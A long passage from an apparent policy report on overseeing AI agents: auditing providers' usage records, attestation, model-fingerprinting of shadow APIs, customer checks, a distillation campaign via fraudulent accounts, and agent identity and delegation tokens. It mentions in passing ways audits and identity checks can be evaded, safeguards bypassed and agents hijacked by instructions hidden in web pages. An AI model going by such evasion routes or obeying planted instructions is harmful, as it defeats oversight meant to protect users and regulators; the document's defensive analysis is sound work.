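Ansari assigned the ratings alone, then had a second person rate seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two agreed on five. The second rater was one level more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning traces. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This version of kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. Without partial credit, kappa is 0.53, and seven items are too few for either figure to be reliable. Under the second rater's scores, thirteen mechanisms would count as deployable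 instead of fifteen.

The ratings are also based on the assumption that a company follows its own procedures. Ansari dropped that assumption by judging each mechanism against four kinds of adversary: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards. Each kind was considered at three levels of capability, the highest being an adversary with the resources of a state. The mechanisms do best against an ordinary user with few resources, against whom thirteen of the twenty are adequate. Six are adequate against a user of medium capability, and three against a state-level user.

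Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Seventeen are inadequate because the state can use its own machines, where a provider's meters, filters and account rules do not apply. The other three give partial protection. Attestation and signed tool calls depend on cryptographic keys that even a government would have to work to compromise, and rate limits would matter if the state needed a commercial platform to operate at scale. The rating for rate limits seems optimistic for a government with large data centres, and the rating for attestation assumes that vendors will have brought it to market. The second rater checked only readiness, so these judgements are Ansari's alone, but another rater seems unlikely to make the picture better for regulators.

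### Auditing the totals

AI providers keep their own usage records, and the simplest outside check is an audit, in which an outsider with legal access compares records that different people keep for different reasons. Existing audits have other purposes. Anthropic, for instance, publishes certificates under standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company secures and manages its systems, not how many agents it served. An auditor of agent activity would also need to get the logs before they are deleted. OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default.

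An auditor could compare reported tokens with chip-hours, much as one can estimate training compute from either the model or the hardware. Suppose a provider runs the example model on 2,000 H100s and reports 100,000 tasks a day, each using a million tokens. At 50 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete about 142,000 tasks. The provider may be hiding 42,000 tasks, or it may be reporting honestly and running its chips at 35 percent of peak, which is normal for inference because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. The check would therefore expose a provider that left out nine-tenths of its traffic, but not one that left out a tenth.

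### Re-running a sample

An auditor can check for false records, as opposed to missing ones, by re-running some of the provider's records. The provider first hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete records, so that it cannot alter them afterwards. The auditor then picks a random sample, feeds the recorded text through the model and checks whether the model was likely to produce each recorded token.

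The cost is modest. If one record in a hundred is false, a sample of 300 has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

chance of including at least one false record. At 20 chip-minutes each, re-running 300 million-token tasks takes about 100 chip-hours. But the method is suited to catching habitual falsification. If a provider has altered a single record out of a million, the same sample has a 0.03 percent chance of containing it.

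Re-running also has technical limits. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group requests, so even an accurate record may not reproduce exactly. The auditor has to tolerate small differences, which a provider could exploit by serving a slightly compressed copy of the model. The auditor also needs access to the model's parameters, which in practice means working on the provider's premises. Re-running a web search or a payment can't show what happened the first time, so for tool calls the auditor depends on the log or on the records of the business that received the call.

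### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation replaces some of this trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The software runs in a sealed-off part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner cannot easily inspect or change. At start-up, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and model it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider compares the signed fingerprint with that of an approved model. A model retrained to remove its safeguards no longer matches, which is why Ansari finds attestation more useful than output filters against people who modify models.

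The technology for attestation is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support confidential computing, and Google's cloud offers attestation for machines that customers rent. But none of the four vendors lets a customer who calls a model through its API check which model answered. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions rather than to missing technology, and expects they could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Attestation would then show that an approved model ran on a given machine, but it would not cover machines the provider left out of the scheme, and an approved model can still carry out a harmful instruction. A certificate that ties each output to its input, model and hardware would be more useful to an investigator, but it exists only in research.

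Zero-knowledge proofs need no trust in hardware. Along with an answer, the provider sends a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it, and anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters or the user's text. A regulator could therefore verify a provider without reading private messages. But for frontier models, according to Ansari, the extra time and computation needed to make the proof are still orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable. Researchers have demonstrated proofs for small models, and some reduce the work by proving only selected parts of the computation. An agent that makes hundreds of calls would multiply that work. Like attestation, a proof covers only the computations that the provider chose to present, and it doesn't show whether the resulting action was lawful.

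### Testing which model answers

An outsider can question a model without the provider's cooperation and judge from its answers whether it is the model the provider advertises. This matters for metering because a token count cannot be converted into FLOP if the service has replaced a large model with a small one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 "shadow APIs" in use in 187 research papers. These are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell. Zhang and colleagues ran a fingerprint test on three of the services, with eight models each, and 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83 percent) failed. This much-repeated figure suggests that swapping is common, and Xi (2026) cites it in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* as evidence that nobody can take a model's identity on trust. Zhang and colleagues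 do not extend the result to the other 14 services or to official providers.

Their test sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares the style of its answers with a database of known models. In two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In another case, the model sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Four of the eleven failures don't look like attempts to save money, because the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing or an error in the test would explain those four better than fraud.

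To measure the error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three honest and three with substituted models. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 tests of honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the eleven failures are probably real mismatches. A second method, which tests whether two services' answers come from the same distribution, raised false alarms 4.67 percent of the time and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions. Both methods need few queries, with 100 per service used in the first validation and 600 in the second. But the substitutions in the trial copied patterns that the researchers had already seen, and a seller who knew the test could choose others.

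A matching fingerprint also does not guarantee that a service performs as well as the model it claims to run. All three services passed as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions, against 83.8 percent for Google's own API. The fingerprint test did not detect whatever caused the gap. Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal a different model. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B came within two points of GPT-4o-mini, so a buyer who checked only those scores would hardly notice the swap.

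Xi takes up the harder case of an anonymous model, called Ox Alpha, which appeared on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Xi first compared its published settings with the marketplace's catalogue, and matching the maximum input and output lengths reduced 422 candidates to 6. Xi then sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and the candidates and compared the number of input tokens each reported. Model families divide text into tokens differently. If two models divide it the same way, their counts differ by the same amount for every text, because the difference comes only from the hidden instructions that the service adds.

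Ox Alpha's token counts differed from those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 by 75 tokens for short and long texts alike. Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short texts, but not on longer ones. On 23 August Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and the developer confirmed it three days later. In three other cases, where only archived settings were available, the method produced a tentative answer or none. Ox Alpha is one confirmed success, and the token comparison identifies a family of models, not the exact version. It also depends on the usage figures that the service reports, which an intermediary can alter.

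An identity test covers only the period when someone runs it. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the services changed models between requests, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they published.

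## Knowing the customer behind an AI account

Usage records are more informative when the provider knows whose they are. If one company opens a hundred accounts and uses a modest number of tokens on each, its heavy total use can go unnoticed unless the provider knows that the accounts share an owner. Banks have long had to identify their customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are now spreading to companies that rent out chips or sell access to models.

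### The steps of a check

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) describes how American cloud companies would check the identity of foreign customers. If a trading firm in Dubai wanted to rent chips, the cloud company would first collect the firm's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and later the IP addresses from which the firm uses its account. It would confirm the firm's identity using documents, other sources such as databases, or both.

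The cloud company then has to find out who is behind the customer. The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. If a firm has five equal shareholders, each holds only 20 percent, so the cloud company would have to ask who makes the decisions.

In a typical KYC check, the provider next screens the firm and its owners by comparing their names with lists of sanctioned people and companies. It then assigns a risk tier that determines how much more it asks. A university laboratory that wants eight chips for a month might pass at once, while a newly registered company that wants a thousand chips and has no visible business would face more questions.

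Under the proposed rule, identity checks would continue after the account opens. Customers would have to report new owners, and the provider would periodically verify their information again. The provider would also need written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

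Compute providers and model providers can both run customer checks, but they learn about different people. A compute provider has relatively few large customers, so it can investigate them. When the customer is a model provider, though, the check does not cover that provider's users. The model provider knows its own account holders and can see what they ask for, but it may have hundreds of millions of them. Checks on compute are therefore most useful against organisations that run their own models, while checks on model accounts are most useful against people who use somebody else's.

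### Compute providers

In 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier models. Customers who rent less would be exempt. Export controls could stop a company from buying advanced chips but not from renting them. A provider can cut off a renter's access at any time, but nobody can cut off access to a chip that has already been shipped.

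The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal had no such threshold for its identity checks, which applied to every foreign customer of American cloud infrastructure. A separate provision required reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered an ordinary account for sending requests to a finished model. Accounts that belonged entirely to US persons were exempt once the provider had confirmed this.

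The proposal also let providers apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough programme for detecting abuse. Such a programme would look for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity papers, unusual account activity or complaints from victims. The department was thus willing to accept behaviour monitoring instead of systematic identity checks.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue regulations on the same subject, so the 2024 rule had probably not taken effect by then. The bill's title refers to training, but its text would require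 cloud companies to verify all foreign customers, whatever they use the computers for. The companies would also have to alert the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency when a customer had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a category taken from the tax code.

The rule that did take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works through export licences and has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's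 *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

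990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A cluster of that size, with 760 chips, would take more than two years to complete the example training run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could complete about 55,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each per day. The threshold is low enough to cover a large fleet of agents as well as a training cluster, and the bureau says it is concerned with "training or running" advanced models. The rule is therefore one of the few that apply to inference capacity, although a data centre can comply without knowing what any agent does.

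A data centre has to learn several things about its customers to find out whether it is above the threshold. It needs to know where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. It must also work out how much computing power such customers receive in total. If several sites share work as a single system, their capacity is added together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs to know what its customer is running.

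In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot protect itself by not asking. The duty continues after the chips arrive, so an operator that begins supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company years later will need a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

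Intermediaries make these questions hard to answer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a firm's ownership papers may not mention the company it works for. The new rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a listed company, so the data centre has to ask about its customer's customers too. The bureau has also added a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a US company.

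### Model providers

Model providers began asking for identity documents largely on their own initiative. In 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API, which required a government-issued identity document from someone at the organisation. In February 2026 it went further for cybersecurity work, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. A request to find vulnerabilities "in my code" might come from a developer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. The wording doesn't distinguish the two, so OpenAI treats the person's identity as further evidence. Security professionals who pass its checks can do work that the model's safeguards might otherwise block.

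OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into levels. According to OpenAI's help page, customers approved for Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from the stronger GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, OpenAI must separately approve the customer's organisation, and requests must come from internet addresses it has approved. These levels resemble a bank's risk tiers, but they depend on the model's abilities as well as on the customer.

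Individual applicants show a government identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a hardware key, a small physical device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. Biometric Update reported that the requirement would start on 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's help page gave existing users until 1 October. The identity check links a person to the account, and the key makes it much harder for someone with a stolen password to use it.

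Hardware keys help less with agents. A person can touch a key when logging in, but an agent running unattended usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. Restricting requests to approved internet addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, limits what a thief can do with a copied API key. Okta, a company that sells login software, recommends replacing permanent API keys with credentials that expire quickly. This advice makes sense because an expired credential is useless to a thief or a reseller, though Okta would profit if providers followed it.

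According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would have Persona verify some new accounts. Users show a government-issued identity document and take a live selfie so that Persona can compare their face with the photograph on the document. This makes it harder to open an account with a stolen passport, but someone could still pay a stranger to open one with the stranger's own passport. The check would then confirm the identity of a real person who has nothing to do with the agent.

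### Sixteen million exchanges

Checking accounts one at a time can miss a campaign spread across many of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. By its count, the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. If each exchange was one request, an agent that makes 100 requests per task would reach that number in seven tasks.

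The average conceals big differences. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges per account, and some of those accounts might have stood out by volume alone. But a few thousand requests is not unusual for a busy programmer. The content was also unremarkable. One example Anthropic gives is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its findings on real data. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

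Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which in some cases helped Anthropic confirm who was responsible.

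Anthropic made the accusation and is the main source of evidence for it. It also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Outsiders can't examine the data that link the accounts to particular companies. Anthropic's claim that it found large groups of coordinated accounts is easier to accept than its claim about who was behind them, because it could detect the coordination from its ordinary records without guessing who was giving the orders.

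Identity checks would have made some of the 24,000 accounts harder to open, and Anthropic did respond by tightening verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. But a well-funded company can pay people to lend their names, and checking each account separately would not have shown that the accounts belonged together. Identity data help most when the provider can search them for shared owners, cards and devices. Such searches would also help link the accounts of a fraud operation that splits its agents among many of them.

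### Resellers and accounts for sale

The accused companies got much of their access through resellers. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts that are spread across its own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, and that replace each account it bans with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. To trace such a network, Anthropic needs information from the cloud companies, which hold the account records for customers on their platforms. It says it now shares technical signs of these campaigns with them, other AI laboratories and the authorities.

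Okta examined some smaller resellers from the buyer's side. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and took payment in cryptocurrency. It said it acquired accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and sent each buyer's requests through one account in its pool. A badly configured page on its site revealed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another reseller, Ecomagent, said its low prices came from credits meant for start-ups.

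When a request comes from such a pool, the model provider may know nothing about the person whose agent is at work, however much it knows about the account holder. The reseller can see that person's requests, but many resellers don't ask for personal information, and some may not pass on the buyer's internet address. The shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues tested are part of the same trade. Some of them substituted cheaper models, so a buyer may not know which model is answering.

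The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required American companies to ensure that foreign resellers of their cloud services ran their own identity checks, and to drop within 30 days any reseller they knew had failed to correct its faults. This can work for a reseller with a contract, but Poison Claude presumably looked to Amazon like a series of new customers, each claiming an introductory offer.

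Free offers also attract automated sign-ups. At an AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 suspicious attempts to register from 251 internet addresses between June 2023 and July 2026, about 420 per address. A provider can block attempts this concentrated without asking for identity documents. Blocking is harder when fraudsters route their traffic through household connections, because it could also shut out legitimate customers. Okta has not seen passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a user's device, in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, and it recommends that AI providers require them. It accepts that a determined person could still open an account by hand, but opening thousands would cost much more.

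### A directive that no provider could apply

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone.

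An ordinary identity check would have helped only a little. American driving licences do not prove citizenship, and a check on a business customer shows who owns the company, not each employee's nationality. One of the customers who lost access was Legion LegalTech, a start-up in San Jose that makes AI tools for lawyers. When a lawyer at a client firm uses one of Legion's tools, Anthropic sees a request from Legion's account. To apply the order person by person, Anthropic would have needed Legion, and every other business customer, to know the nationality of each of its users.

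Other American rules apply different tests to the same person. The 2024 proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so a Canadian engineer working in San Jose would not have been foreign. The November 2026 rule on chips depends on where the engineer's employer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on the engineer's nationality. Under the June directive, the engineer was a foreign national and could not use the models. A provider that had collected only the information one of these rules required would not have been ready to comply with the next. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users.

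The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Mayer Brown considered the order unprecedented, because the department had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

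On 26 June the department exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The revised restrictions were much easier to apply, because Anthropic could check each account against a list of approved organisations without having to ask about individual employees. After a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which removed the order that Legion wanted the court to cancel. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lifting the restrictions did not settle whether export law covers remote use of a model.

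### Whom to check

Anthropic could have kept the two models running for some customers if it had already verified them in enough detail. That is a possible reason to check everybody in advance, but doing so would require hundreds of millions of people to hand over identity documents, mostly for homework, recipes and office correspondence. People with something to hide could go to a reseller, and storing the documents would create a privacy risk. OpenAI checks only people who want high-risk capabilities. It therefore affects far fewer users and requires identification where it matters most, in work that looks the same whether the purpose is defence or attack.

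Even a narrow programme excludes legitimate users. Individual applicants to Daybreak must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, an eligible hardware key and an account in a supported region. If a security researcher fails the identity check, customer support cannot override or explain the result. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process and, after correcting it, removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and asked those users to verify their identity and apply again, without a guarantee that they would regain access. A legitimate user could lose access this way while repairing a hospital's network, so such a programme needs a quick way to recheck people.

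Checks on high-risk capabilities also miss harm that needs only ordinary ones. The companies in the distillation case wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, which Anthropic sells to all its customers. An agent that sends false invoices needs little more than good prose and an email account. For this kind of abuse, it makes more sense for providers to let people open accounts easily, look for links between accounts, and ask for proof of identity when a linked group grows large or behaves strangely. Providers then apply the strictest checks to a few suspicious groups, though they will still miss small operations that don't attract attention.

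Verification makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but it is weak evidence of what their agent will do. An honest, verified company can give its agent a careless instruction, or the agent can follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page. Even approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak remain subject to its usage policies, and OpenAI's systems can still block, slow or reroute their requests.

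## Identifying the agent to the outside world

A model provider may have checked the passport of the person behind an account, but an airline that gets a booking from that person's agent sees only a name, a card number and a choice of seat. The booking does not show whether the cardholder asked for the flight, whether the agent misread an instruction, or which company could stop the agent. A bank that receives a payment order has the same problem, as does an agent that receives an offer from another agent.

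An agent's request often looks as though a person sent it. People commonly share their passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If an agent uses a customer's password to buy a plane ticket, the airline's records show that the customer logged in and bought it, whether or not the customer knew about the purchase.

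Some people in finance call the remedy "Know Your Agent", after know-your-customer checks. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that a market needs a way to establish who authorised an agent's action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, and whether the service was delivered, as well as a way to reconstruct the events afterwards. Banks' procedures for accepting customers prevent a program from becoming a counterparty without being vetted. On public blockchains, a program can already hold a wallet and trade, so Gong expects agents to start dealing with each other there.

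### Four things an identifier can name

Suppose a travel app offers an agent built on another company's model, and a traveller asks the agent to buy a flight to Lisbon. An identifier attached to the agent's request could identify any of four things.

| What it names | What the airline can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Look up test results and known weaknesses | Which of the many agents running on that model sent the request |
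| The running instance | Connect this request with others from the same run, and report a fault in it | Who answers for it |
| The deployer, here the travel app | Contact a company that can stop the agent | What the traveller asked for |
| The person represented | Know whose booking it is | Whether that person agreed to this purchase |

The running instance is the least familiar of these. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users want different things or an attacker has hijacked one. An account or API key can't distinguish two instances that belong to the same customer. Including the model's name in the request doesn't help either, since anyone can type it.

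The ID that Chan and colleagues propose consists of an identifier and some attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. As attributes, they tentatively suggest a link to the system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up its maintenance history. They would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's agent operates critical infrastructure.

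The links between instances could help the police trace an agent that creates sub-agents at several companies and has each of them make scam phone calls. If the telephone company recorded an ID with every call, the police could follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could also avoid being traced through IDs by using a company that issues none, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

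An ID is of little use if people can fake it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a respected company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration in transit, and digital signatures expose invented IDs. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the company running the agent has to bind the ID cryptographically to each message the agent sends. These measures don't ensure that the ID's contents are accurate, and developers don't always keep their documentation current. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

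### Buying the flight

An ID of this kind describes an agent but doesn't specify what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds this permission by building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let a calendar service read an airline itinerary without the airline password. The design uses three small signed files, called tokens. One describes the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token specifies what the user allows the agent to do.

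To buy the Lisbon flight, the traveller would first log in to an identity provider such as Google and register the agent there. A model provider could also play this role. The traveller would then sign a delegation token that permits, say, one refundable economy ticket to Lisbon for at most €300 within the next two hours. The token contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can transfer the permission to another agent.

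Ordinary software has to be able to check the limits, and it cannot check a request for "something cheap". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the traveller's wishes into precise rules for the traveller to approve. The translation can go wrong, an attacker may manipulate it, and people who get too many requests for approval stop reading them. South and colleagues therefore rely mainly on limits to resources, such as which accounts the agent can open and how much it can spend. Those limits hold even if someone deceives the model. The booking service keeps the card number and enforces the spending limit, and the number never enters the agent's instructions.

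The agent signs its request with a private key. The airline can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to create signatures. NIST recommends a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to such a private key. Without it, most tokens work for anyone who presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps the agent's key in hardware and sends certain actions to the user's own device for approval.

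In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, according to *Provable Authority* (2026), a payment carries proof of the user's authorisation in a signed mandate that includes a fingerprint of the transaction. If someone changes the amount from €280 to €2,800 in transit, the fingerprint no longer matches.

The airline now verifies the signatures, confirms that the token belongs to this agent, and checks that the token has not expired and the traveller has not revoked it. It then compares the ticket with the limits. A refundable economy seat at €280 passes, while one at €340 needs a new permission from the traveller. The airline cannot see what the agent is doing elsewhere. If the agent presents the same €300 permission to two airlines at once, each may find it valid, leaving the traveller with two tickets. *Provable Authority* proposes to prevent this by setting the money aside first and then issuing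 a credential that works only once.

The checks also produce evidence for a later dispute. Under agency law, a person can be bound by a deal that their human representative reasonably appeared to have authority to make, even if they never granted that authority. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how courts will apply this rule to AI agents. With a signed token, the airline can show what the traveller allowed, so it does not have to argue that the agent appeared to have authority.

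If the traveller's plans change, the identity provider marks the token as revoked. An airline that checks with the provider before each sale will see this at once, but one that checks only signatures will accept the token until it expires. A ten-minute token lifetime would limit that delay to ten minutes. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should also stop actions the agent has already queued, and should leave the traveller's account with the airline intact. Revocation cannot undo a purchase, so the traveller benefits from having asked for a refundable ticket.

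### Passing the job to another agent

The agent may deal with the airline through another agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user whose agent asks a booking agency's agent for a cheap flight. The agency's agent then asks the airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Any of the three agents could be at fault, and the user can't tell which to blame when asking for a refund.

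Permissions should shrink at each handover. The agency's agent needs permission to buy one ticket for up to €300, but it doesn't need access to the traveller's calendar. Common tokens don't guarantee this, according to *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. These tokens usually carry a fixed set of permissions. Whether a later token stays within the permissions of an earlier one often depends on the issuer's policy, which the airline cannot check from the token. The airline may also have no agreement with the company that issued the original permission.

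One remedy is a type of token called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists a system that uses macaroons for agents. South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent restate the limits in its own system's terms and wait for the sender or the user to approve the restatement. That could catch a misunderstanding about business class before anyone pays, provided the receiving agent then keeps to the limits as restated.

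Revocation is also harder in a chain, because the agency's agent works for many travellers. VERA, a scheme described in the same survey, revokes a single link and lets a shared agent keep its access if another valid line of permission supports it. But no scheme can make up for a missing link, because, as *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports in citing a formal result, one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. Without a verifiable link to the traveller, the airline could identify the agency's agent perfectly and still not know whether the traveller wanted the ticket.

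Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant record its own part of the chain and pass along a shared reference, so that an auditor could later put the records together. Their architecture is meant for reconstructing events after they happen, so it might show which agent turned a cheap fare into an expensive one, but only after the traveller had paid.

### The state of the standards

Most of the parts needed to identify agents already exist, but companies have not settled on one way to combine them. Engineers took up a proposal at the IETF called Web Bot Auth, which would let automated programs sign their web requests, and the Internet Society listed a session on it in 2025. A signature lets a site recognise the holder of a particular key wherever the request comes from, but it doesn't show whom the program is acting for unless the message includes that too. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol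 authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have their own protocol for checkout, so a shop may have to support several schemes at once.

Work on tracing delegation is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session, which could lead to a formal working group, on how to record who started an action, under which authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history page of the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). A session on the subject took place at the following meeting, in San Francisco in November, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft that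 the IETF has not adopted.

A July session discussed whether to form a working group on how agents should communicate, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. A more modest standard, which gives each running program in a company's systems a credential tied to its own key, was further along. Its editors hoped that month to finish it before the San Francisco meeting, according to IETF notes.

NIST is still deciding what to do about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper, published in February, on applying existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments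 and a request for more, but a draft project description had not yet been published. The centre usually produces a worked example and practical guidance, which companies do not have to follow.

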